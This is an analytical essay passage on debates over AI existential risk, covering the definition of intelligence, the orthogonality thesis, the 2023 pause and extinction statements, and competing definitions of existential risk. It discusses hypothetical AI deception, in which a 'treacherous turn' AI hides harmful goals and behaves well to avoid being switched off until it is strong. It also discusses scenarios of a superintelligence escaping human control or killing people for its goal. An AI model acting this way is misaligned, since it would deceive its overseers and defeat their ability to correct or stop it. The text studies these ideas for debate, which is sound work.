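All this is evidence for H2 by the standard that Dubhashi set, and it makes "exceedingly small" hard to defend. Häggström was right that the limits of 2017's machines do not refute an argument about a future breakthrough. The other half of the objection has held up better, since nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence as climate scientists estimate warming. Faster progress does not make such an estimate possible, because a capable machine is dangerous only if it also has the wrong goals or the wrong owner.

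Goals are harder to observe than abilities. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being switched off, and strikes once it is strong enough. The philosopher John Danaher compared this to a defence of belief in God which holds that apparently pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond our understanding. He argued that in both cases things may be the opposite of what they seem, and we can no longer rely on experience. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might exist already. Häggström called the parallel "highly worrying" and admitted that he did not know what to make of it.

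Danaher's comparison shows why good behaviour, from any number of machines, cannot prove that such machines never hide their aims. Bad behaviour is still informative, because catching one machine hiding its aims would refute that claim. Popper's swans are therefore a better model here than they were for H1 and H2.

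## Does intelligence mean one thing in the argument?

Dubhashi complained in a technical paper that nobody had clearly defined superintelligence. Between 2016 and 2019, several writers and speakers took a more specific version of this complaint to the general public, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity, so it makes no sense to fear a machine that has vastly more of it than we do.

### Squirrels and centre fielders

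In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, Kelly (2017) named Hawking, Musk and Tegmark among the people whose predictions worried his audiences. In the copy on his website, The Technium, titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has a measure that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet we don't conclude that either is smarter than we are.

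*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparison meaningless. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Its writer is worse than every professional at all of these, so every professional is the better centre fielder, and nobody has to weigh throwing against running to decide this. A commenter objected that we know which skills make a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. That is true, though Müller and Bostrom's survey had used the human professions as a rough substitute.

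Kelly has a better argument about trade-offs. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so he expects a general-purpose mind, like a Swiss army knife, to do each task worse than a specialised one. This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a dangerous machine would only have to outdo human beings, who are generalists too, and it could use a calculator just as we do.

Kelly also asked what evidence we have that human intelligence is not already the maximum. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and fellow sceptic, had given a good answer the year before in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had no direct way to produce one. Likewise, there may be minds much cleverer than ours that engineers could build but evolution could not.

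### Woolly definitions and fast minds

Cegłowski complained about "wooly definitions". He said that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, skill at designing AI, understanding people, using language, or predicting the future. Without a definition, he argued, we don't know whether a machine could maximise it. He suggested that anything much cleverer than a human might be crippled by despair.

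The items on his list, like Bostrom's six superpowers, are each clearer than the phrase they replace. Naming the skills separately also makes it easier to notice the assumption that the same machine will have all of them, which the single word "intelligence" hides. Cegłowski offered no evidence that ability causes despair.

Cegłowski also rejected the orthogonality thesis, because he thought that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. He thought a paperclip machine would more probably write poems about paperclips than destroy the universe. To show that a brilliant agent may not want to improve itself or conquer anything, he described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. But the roommate is also an example of orthogonality, since his intelligence did not give him a loftier goal.

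The computer scientist Yorick Wilks objected to the idea that one kind of superintelligence, based on speed, would lead to another, based on quality. He pointed out that very fast calculators had existed for decades without anyone thinking them intelligent. Faster processors had not by themselves improved the quality of AI, he said; improvements had come from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity.

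The comparison with calculators misses Bostrom's point, because his "speed superintelligence" is an entire human-like mind running fast. A good scientist with a thousand years to think would probably have better ideas than she would in a month, perhaps including ideas about how to build minds. Wilks made a stronger point when he noted that thinking faster does not speed up physical actions. Kelly similarly argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading and thinking alone, because that requires experiments, and experiments on living things take time.

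### Is there any general intelligence?

The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, denying that general intelligence exists at all. His summary, reprinted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins with the claim that "intelligence is situational" and depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when its performance is averaged over every possible problem. He argued that humans are good at the problem of being human, much as an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus.

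Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about coins. Suppose we want to predict the next throw of a coin that may be biased. One method is always to give heads a probability of 73 per cent. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the number of throws plus two. After four heads and no tails, the estimate is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about two thirds. A fixed method that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is exactly right for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but far off for one that does so 7 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule is more general because it does well with both coins after a couple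 of hundred throws. A person is more general still, because a person can also notice patterns. If the throws keep repeating heads, tails, tails for long enough, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each throw.

The theorem does not contradict this. Most of the "possible problems" it averages over contain no pattern, so after a thousand heads in a row, tails would be as likely as heads. Nothing could learn in such a world, but ours has patterns, and some methods work on a wider range of its problems than others. Humans, for example, can do things octopuses can't, such as walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from the theorem, but it ranks only a few methods of prediction and doesn't show that any two minds can be compared on a single scale.

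In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) explains that he thought AI had mostly succeeded at specific tasks such as playing chess, and such success is arguably not intelligence. If two people play chess equally well, but one learned in a year and the other in twenty, the quick learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He also designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test machines for this ability.

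A machine could learn too slowly to count as intelligent by Chollet's definition and still be dangerous. If it had practised hacking for the equivalent of a thousand human lifetimes, it could do harm however slowly it had learned. But a machine that tried to overpower humanity would meet resistance it had never practised against, and its speed of learning would then matter a great deal. The extinction argument therefore depends partly on intelligence in Chollet's sense.

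### A formula for intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted one that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could describe, such as a maze, a game of chess or a simulated stock market. In each, the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

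Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. The weights must shrink because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would give an infinite total, but that alone does not show that simplicity should decide which environments count most.

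The definition is formal, and it gives a squirrel, a calculator and a human being each a single number, which Kelly thought nobody could do. However, nobody can calculate the number exactly. That would require finding the shortest program for each environment, and no general method can determine which of the shorter candidates eventually give the right output and which run for ever. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

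The definition is not objective either, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, known as the "reference machine". As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the only environments are chess and delivering parcels. The Player is good at chess and the Courier is good at deliveries. In language A it takes 2 bits to describe chess and 4 to describe deliveries, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. In language B the lengths are swapped, so deliveries get the larger weight.

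| Agent | Reward in chess | Reward in deliveries | Intelligence in language A | Intelligence in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Courier | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

In language A, for example, the Player scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16, or about 0.238. The Player is nearly twice as intelligent as the Courier in language A and less than half as intelligent in language B, although neither has changed.

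Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that intelligence by this measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". For pure prediction, the choice of language does limited harm. A translator of fixed length turns programs in one language into programs in the other, and a predictor sees what happens next whether or not it guessed correctly, so enough data will make up for a poor choice. An agent that has to act may never see the data it needs. If it starts out believing that leaving the room is fatal, it will stay inside and never learn otherwise. This problem affects even AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed to choose the best action given weights like those in the formula. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen.

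The argument about the centre fielder does not solve this problem in general. An agent that scored 0.95 at chess and 0.9 at deliveries would beat both the Player and the Courier in any language, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments. Two different agents must at some point act differently, and some computable environment rewards what the apparently stupid agent did and punishes what the clever one did. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports, as a mathematical result in AIXI's favour, that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. By Leike and Hutter's proof, the same is true of every agent, even one that does nothing.

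The extinction argument concerns laboratories, markets, computer networks and battlefields on Earth. A machine that outdid us in all of them would be dangerous whichever programming language we used to define the universal measure, and however it performed in hypothetical environments that reward a brick for doing nothing. The measure's failure is a bigger problem for claims that need a scale, such as Bostrom's equation for how fast intelligence grows.

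Legg and Hutter's formula also treats the reward as given. An agent that stopped collecting rewards because it decided they were not worth having would count as less intelligent by this definition, even if its reasons were good.

### Two meanings, one argument

Wilks asked why a superintelligence would keep the goals it started with. He reasoned that it could override anything its programmers had put in, so it would keep a fixed goal only by choice, and he complained that Bostrom never explained why it would choose to. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that an agent is more likely to get what it now wants if it goes on wanting it. But it is still fair to ask whether something that understands nearly everything would fail to notice that its goal is silly.

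Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, built a formal objection on this question. Vincent Müller had run the survey of experts with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon was his colleague at Eindhoven. They state the standard argument as follows:

- Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Orthogonality thesis: an agent may have any goals, however intelligent it is.
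- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

The singularity claim is stronger than the argument needs, since a machine that *might* escape control is enough for a risk. Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They wrote that they were "not just complaining that central terms are undefined". Their objection was that the argument equivocates on "intelligence", as someone would equivocate on "good" by concluding that Anna keeps her promises because she is a good dentist.

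In their view, the singularity claim is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. In the singularity claim, we imagine a machine like ourselves but more intelligent, which outwits us because it understands people, institutions and its own situation. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, distilled from more than 70 others, is of the instrumental kind. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, orthogonality would hold for only part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might lead it to change its goals.

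Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. They thought the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible if both premises are about general intelligence. Human beings reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A machine that greatly exceeds our abilities in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

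If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is hard to defend. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, is already superintelligent at finding means to its end, but it is no threat to anyone because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it runs on electricity and that people can turn it off. Müller and Cannon regarded this ability to move between narrow and wide "frames" as a mark of general intelligence. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

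Müller and Cannon illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligent system whose only goal is to win at Go. People who warn of existential risk expect it to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon found this distinction arbitrary, and asked why a machine that can see that electricity is relevant to its game can't also see that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

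They considered two assumptions that would rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. The other is that the machine might discover that its goal is wrong and not be moved to change it. They thought that anyone who relies on either assumption should state it and defend it. They acknowledged that an AI that is merely very good at finding means to its goals could still do enormous damage "if designed or used badly", and that they might have made a mistake somewhere.

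### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within months that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He could not think of any aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, so he saw no reason to define a separate kind.

Häggström agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, because by definition it can do whatever we can. He was less sure how often it would, but he expected that reflection would rarely lead it to change that goal. A paperclip machine, for example, might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Because its goal would not have changed yet, it would still judge by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it is nearly always better to keep making them.

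He described an exception in which a machine built to make paperclips would change its goal. A more powerful machine captures it and can read its goals. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine becomes an environmentalist, and offers a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, if it agrees. The paperclip machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal for the sake of the original one.

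Häggström then noted that when Müller and Cannon called a thought "accessible" to a machine, they might have meant either that the machine can consider whether a statement is true or that it can conclude that the statement is true. We can all consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent we are, the less likely we are to conclude that it is, because the statement is false. AlphaGo+++ can likewise consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility, everything else being equal". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this statement is also false, because killing people without affecting the number of wins doesn't change the utility. AlphaGo+++'s intelligence might therefore lead it to reject the statement.

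If "negative utility" means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine can recognize that killing everyone has negative utility and still do it. It knows that people suffer, but it chooses its plans by how many games they will help it win. It understands morality in this sense the way a person can understand the rules of a religion they don't believe in.

Häggström admitted one way in which Müller and Cannon could still be right, which he called the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. If all three hold, the paperclip machine would probably abandon its goal. We might still die out, because we don't know what the moral truths are. If only pleasure matters, for example, the machine ought to replace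 us with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom had discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise, in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure.

### Which steps hold

Häggström is right about the frames. A machine that looks beyond the Go board and notices the power supply is considering a wider range of means, but it still judges them by whether they help it win. Judging whether winning matters is a different activity. Müller and Cannon's general changes her mind about a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she isn't questioning a final goal. Neither is their adult who lets a child win at chess, because the adult mainly wanted the child to have fun all along. The line they call arbitrary therefore has a clear basis, which is whether a thought is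 useful for the goal the machine already has.

AIXI supports the same conclusion. Hutter defined it to act in every computable environment, so its frame is as wide as possible, and Müller and Cannon themselves note that such systems have no room for revising their rewards. AIXI cannot run on any real computer, so we can learn little from it about the machines people will build. But it shows that a very broad intelligence can, without contradiction, have a fixed goal.

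Some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the machine could not have would even be useful to it. A machine that breaks its promises will find it harder to make deals, and one with inconsistent goals will waste effort. It would have reason to keep promises only while it needs people's trust.

The standard argument is therefore valid if "intelligence" means very wide-ranging instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon still exposed a real fault in how people state it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all domains of interest", so readers may expect it to include moral insight, but none of the six superpowers he lists is ethics.

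Häggström's argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine's final goal stays fixed. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't work out that ecosystems are more valuable and switch to preserving them. Häggström answered that if a machine did so, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips and must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, no behaviour could show that a machine had changed its final goal through moral insight. In the 2021 paper he conceded that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

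The circularity matters because the argument about paperclips and ecosystems works only for a machine that already has one clear goal and judges everything by it. Human beings mostly don't work that way. Häggström thought that our flexibility comes from confusion about what we want, and he doubted whether we have final goals at all. If so, we are generally intelligent without a fixed final goal, and we are the only such example we know well. If future machines are like us in this, reflection could change their goals a great deal, for better or worse. Whether they do resemble us depends on how people build them, and we can't settle that by analyzing the word "intelligence".

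Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on these questions at Bostrom's institute, suggested to Häggström a way to picture the options between these extremes. In his picture, a machine's goal is a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always settles at the true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of places where it can settle, some good for us and some bad. People working on alignment would then need to start the machine near a good one.

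Finally, Häggström argued that since nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, the risk is not zero and the conclusion of the standard argument stands. If someone gives the Tall Order a probability of 40 per cent, thinks we would be safe if it is true, and otherwise expects a catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10 per cent, or 6 per cent. This result depends mainly on the 10 per cent figure, which the analysis of intelligence does not supply. Häggström said that he did not mean a tiny risk and that his own estimate for the next hundred years was about 10 per cent, and he referred readers to one of his books for the reasons.

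### What is possible and what is likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to make two claims. Müller and Cannon's objection concerns only the weaker one, that great intelligence *can* go with almost any goal. The stronger claim is that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so we can't infer anything about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is.

The name "orthogonality thesis" makes the weak and strong senses of the thesis easy to confuse. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, but two quantities can be axes and still be correlated. Height and weight are an example, since a very tall person can be very light, but tall people usually weigh more. Statisticians often call two quantities "orthogonal" when they are uncorrelated, so a reader who knows the word from statistics will naturally take the thesis in its strong sense.

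Bostrom argued for the weak claim, and Häggström's defence supports it. But we can't infer from that claim how likely a dangerous machine is. It would be true whether ninety-nine of the first hundred superintelligent machines turned out to be kind or only one did.

Even the strong claim would not make disaster likely by itself. If dentistry and murder are unrelated, dentists are as likely to be murderers as anyone else, and few people are murderers. To get from the strong claim to probable extinction, we also have to assume that most of the goals a machine might have are bad for us, and that the machine gets its goal more or less at random. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to worries about AI, lists the reply that an AI "is not pulled at random" from the space of possible minds. The reply is sensible, because companies want to sell machines that do what their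 customers ask. But they may fail, since a machine may end up with goals that nobody chose, as Tegmark's example of contraception suggests.

The weak claim, that intelligence can serve any goal, matters most when someone wants a dangerous machine, because it implies that intelligence can serve that person's goal too. Yampolskiy considered deliberate misuse the strongest argument against the sceptics, since showing that one kind of accident won't happen doesn't stop someone from building a harmful AI on purpose. The likelihood of such misuse depends on who can build the machine and what they want, and the orthogonality thesis does not help us estimate either.

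## The extinction statements of 2023 and the meaning of existential risk

Häggström and his opponents had argued about orthogonality mostly in journals and on blogs. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone question a language model about nearly anything. Within six months the best-known warnings came from people who build AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. In the same month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI. Bart Selman, who had said in 2015 that people with decades in the field understood the difficulties better than newcomers did, signed both of the main public statements of 2023.

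In 2023, AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton joined the warnings, which answered an old complaint that the most famous people giving them had never worked on AI. Critics now complained that many of the new people giving warnings made money from AI. Neither complaint settles whether the warning is true. Hinton can judge the progress of language models better than Stephen Hawking could, but experience in training neural networks helps much less in judging whether machines will wipe out humanity, because that also depends on governments, weapons and the goals that machines end up with.

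### The pause letter

The first statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Bengio, Russell, Musk, Tegmark, Omohundro and Häggström signed the letter.

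The counter on the Future of Life Institute's website later showed 31,810 signatures. The institute's staff admitted in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early, but they vouched for the names at the top of the list.

The letter never uses the word "extinction", so it is not quite an extinction statement. Its four questions concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and loss of control over civilisation. Its first footnote cites *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* along with a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender and Gebru, who study the harm AI already causes, rejected the letter.

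Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", an objection the institute itself raised in its FAQ. It answered that most researchers consider total training computation a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI took the same approach that October, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

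This is an operational definition, but it measures the computation used to train a system rather than what the system can do. Better training methods produce more capable systems with the same computation. OpenAI had also not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not know the threshold. The vagueness did little harm in practice, because only a handful of companies could train such a system, and a company planning to use ten times GPT-4's computation would have known that the letter was about it.

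The condition for ending the pause was even less clearly defined. The signatories wanted shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard and have centuries of cases to show what counts as reasonable, but nobody had anything similar for the future behaviour of a machine. The institute pointed to the biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, but those biologists could describe the kinds of experiment that worried them. The companies did not pause, so they never had to decide when it would be safe to resume.

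### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released the second statement on 30 May. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement's preamble is more than twice as long as the statement itself.

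Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* counted over 350 signatories to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

"Extinction" is perhaps the clearest word in the debate, because a species is extinct when none of its members is alive. The rest of the statement is much less clear. It gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand this century and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign it. It does not specify whether the danger comes from people who misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen, or from a machine with goals of its own, although the remedies would be quite different.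 "Alongside" could mean that AI belongs on the same list as nuclear war or that it is equally dangerous. The headline of the press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", suggests the stronger meaning.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a menu of thirty proposals "dilutes the message". According to the newspaper's article, *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the steps to take. According to the preamble, the statement should also create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge means that each expert knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it too, which a publicly signed statement can achieve even if its wording is vague.

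Brevity seems to have helped secure agreement, just as the 2015 open letter had gained its range of signatories by demanding little. The pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories, as the New York Times noted. Two months later, their chief executives signed a text that makes no demands of any company. The comparison is imperfect because the two texts had different organisers, but it suggests that dropping the demand mattered more for winning the executives' signatures than leaving terms undefined.

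Agreement of this kind can still have effects. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil recount in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The press release overstated the evidence when it described the signatures as "establishing" that extinction from AI is one of the world's most important problems, since signatures show only what people are willing to sign.

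### Three definitions and a contented village

Specialists usually speak of existential risk, which can mean more than extinction. In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", Bostrom defined it as a risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. The term can also be limited to extinction.

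Suppose a few hundred million people settle in villages with good doctors, elected councils and music in the evenings. They never get beyond the technology of 1900, and they live like this, mostly content, for as long as the Earth can support them.

Suppose all of humanity chose to give up science and live in villages. This would not be an existential catastrophe if only extinction counted, but it would be one under Bostrom's 2002 definition. He called such an outcome a "crunch", in which human life goes on but humanity can never develop into something "posthuman", with abilities far beyond ours. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends largely on whether the villagers could still take up science again. If they could but preferred not to, they would have kept their potential without using it. If they had renounced technology for good, Ord would count their world as a dystopia, even though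 they chose it, partly because a natural disaster would eventually kill them all.

The definitions also disagree about machines. Imagine that machines kill every human being and then build a happy and inventive civilisation of their own.

| Outcome | Bostrom 2002 | Ord 2020 | Extinction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and no intelligent beings follow | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Contented villagers never develop further | Counts | Counts if they cannot change course | Does not count |
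| Machines kill everyone and flourish | May not count | May not count | Counts |
| A war kills half of humanity, and the rest recover | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

It is unclear whether the third outcome counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the machines may be intelligent life that originated on Earth. It is also unclear under Ord's, because he wanted "humanity" to include any new moral agents we create. Most people who heard the warnings of 2023 would have been surprised to learn that, under these definitions, a machine could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe.

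In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in institutes that study these risks, argued that the wide definition tacitly assumes a particular ideal of the future, in which humanity colonises space, transcends its biology and develops technology as far as physics allows. They called this the "techno-utopian approach" and objected that few people share the moral views behind it. They also thought the approach could justify dangerous measures, since almost any sacrifice seems small compared with the loss of an enormous future. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

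Bostrom had published a partial answer in 2013, writing that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable and should therefore preserve our ability to find out and to shape the future accordingly. Ord similarly hoped for a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to anything irreversible. On this view, "potential" only means that humanity can still choose its future, so the definition does not require anyone to want space colonies.

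The answer is convincing when some disaster or tyrant has locked people into a way of life. It is less convincing for the villagers, who have thought about their choice and are happy with it. Treating their decision as a catastrophe comparable to everyone's death requires a view about what people ought to do with their potential, so Cremer and Kemp are right that the wide definition is not neutral.

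Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, still accepted the argument from future generations but no longer liked to use it in public debate. He thought it was simpler to stress that "all of us, and our loved ones" might die within years. That version of the warning does not depend on a contested ideal, though it is open to many other objections.

The word "permanently" also makes the wide definition hard to test, because however long the villagers have gone without a steam turbine, somebody might still invent one. Although no human could confirm extinction afterwards, it would at least happen at a definite time.

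### Loose usage on both sides

People in the public dispute seldom stated which definition they meant. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found critics and supporters equally careless with their terms. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on extinction, discusses lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing. Among supporters, Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms in a 2023 article, and Hendrycks and two colleagues used "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining the difference.

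Swoboda and colleagues proposed that "existential risk" in this debate should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. This would remove most of the confusion, though it would be easier to write "extinction", as Hendrycks's centre did. This definition would also leave out outcomes that many people fear nearly as much, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow.

One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning carefully. The paper reconstructs three popular arguments against worrying about AI and extinction, two of which depend heavily on definitions.

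According to one argument, AI endangers us only through human frailty, meaning recklessness, malice or stupidity, so we should deal with those and need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues replied that several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger when somebody combines their results. A defender of the argument can call this frailty too, since the groups failed to coordinate. But if every human failure counts as frailty, the premise that AI endangers us only through frailty becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

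Another argument is that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can stop. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with electricity and chips, at least until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that humanity could stop at the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists, but dismissed most of the later ones. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as greatly exceeding us in virtually all domains, so they reasoned that it would be better than us at persuasion and finance and would probably get its resources without our consent.

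The argument relies too much on the definition. A much better chess player may still lose if she starts without her queen and both rooks. Similarly, what a machine could do from a weak position depends partly on how carefully people have prepared.

Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found bold claims with little support, and many papers that define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or awareness of its own mortality. Bostrom deliberately left consciousness out of his definition, so the complaint about undefined terms applies more strongly to much of this literature than to him. But the review covers only indexed journals, while much of the main argument appeared in books, reports and blogs, so it cannot show how good the best version of the argument is.

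Bareis and colleagues are not always careful with the term either. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move "the AI X-risk agenda" into the centre of American policy, but Andreessen is an accelerationist. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly and with few rules, and they see fear of extinction as the obstacle.

### The charge of distraction

People worried that stories about superintelligence crowd out more urgent problems even before ChatGPT, and after the two statements of 2023 this worry became an accusation. In 2022 interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain wonderful stories, but that being easy to talk about does not make something the greatest risk.

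Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that AI products already cause wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and faked pornography, and they accused company laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary harms. They also complained that "AI" may refer to a branch of computer science, to its techniques for finding patterns in data, or to a kind of magic dust in sales pitches. The same shifting between meanings had weakened the physicists' 2014 article.

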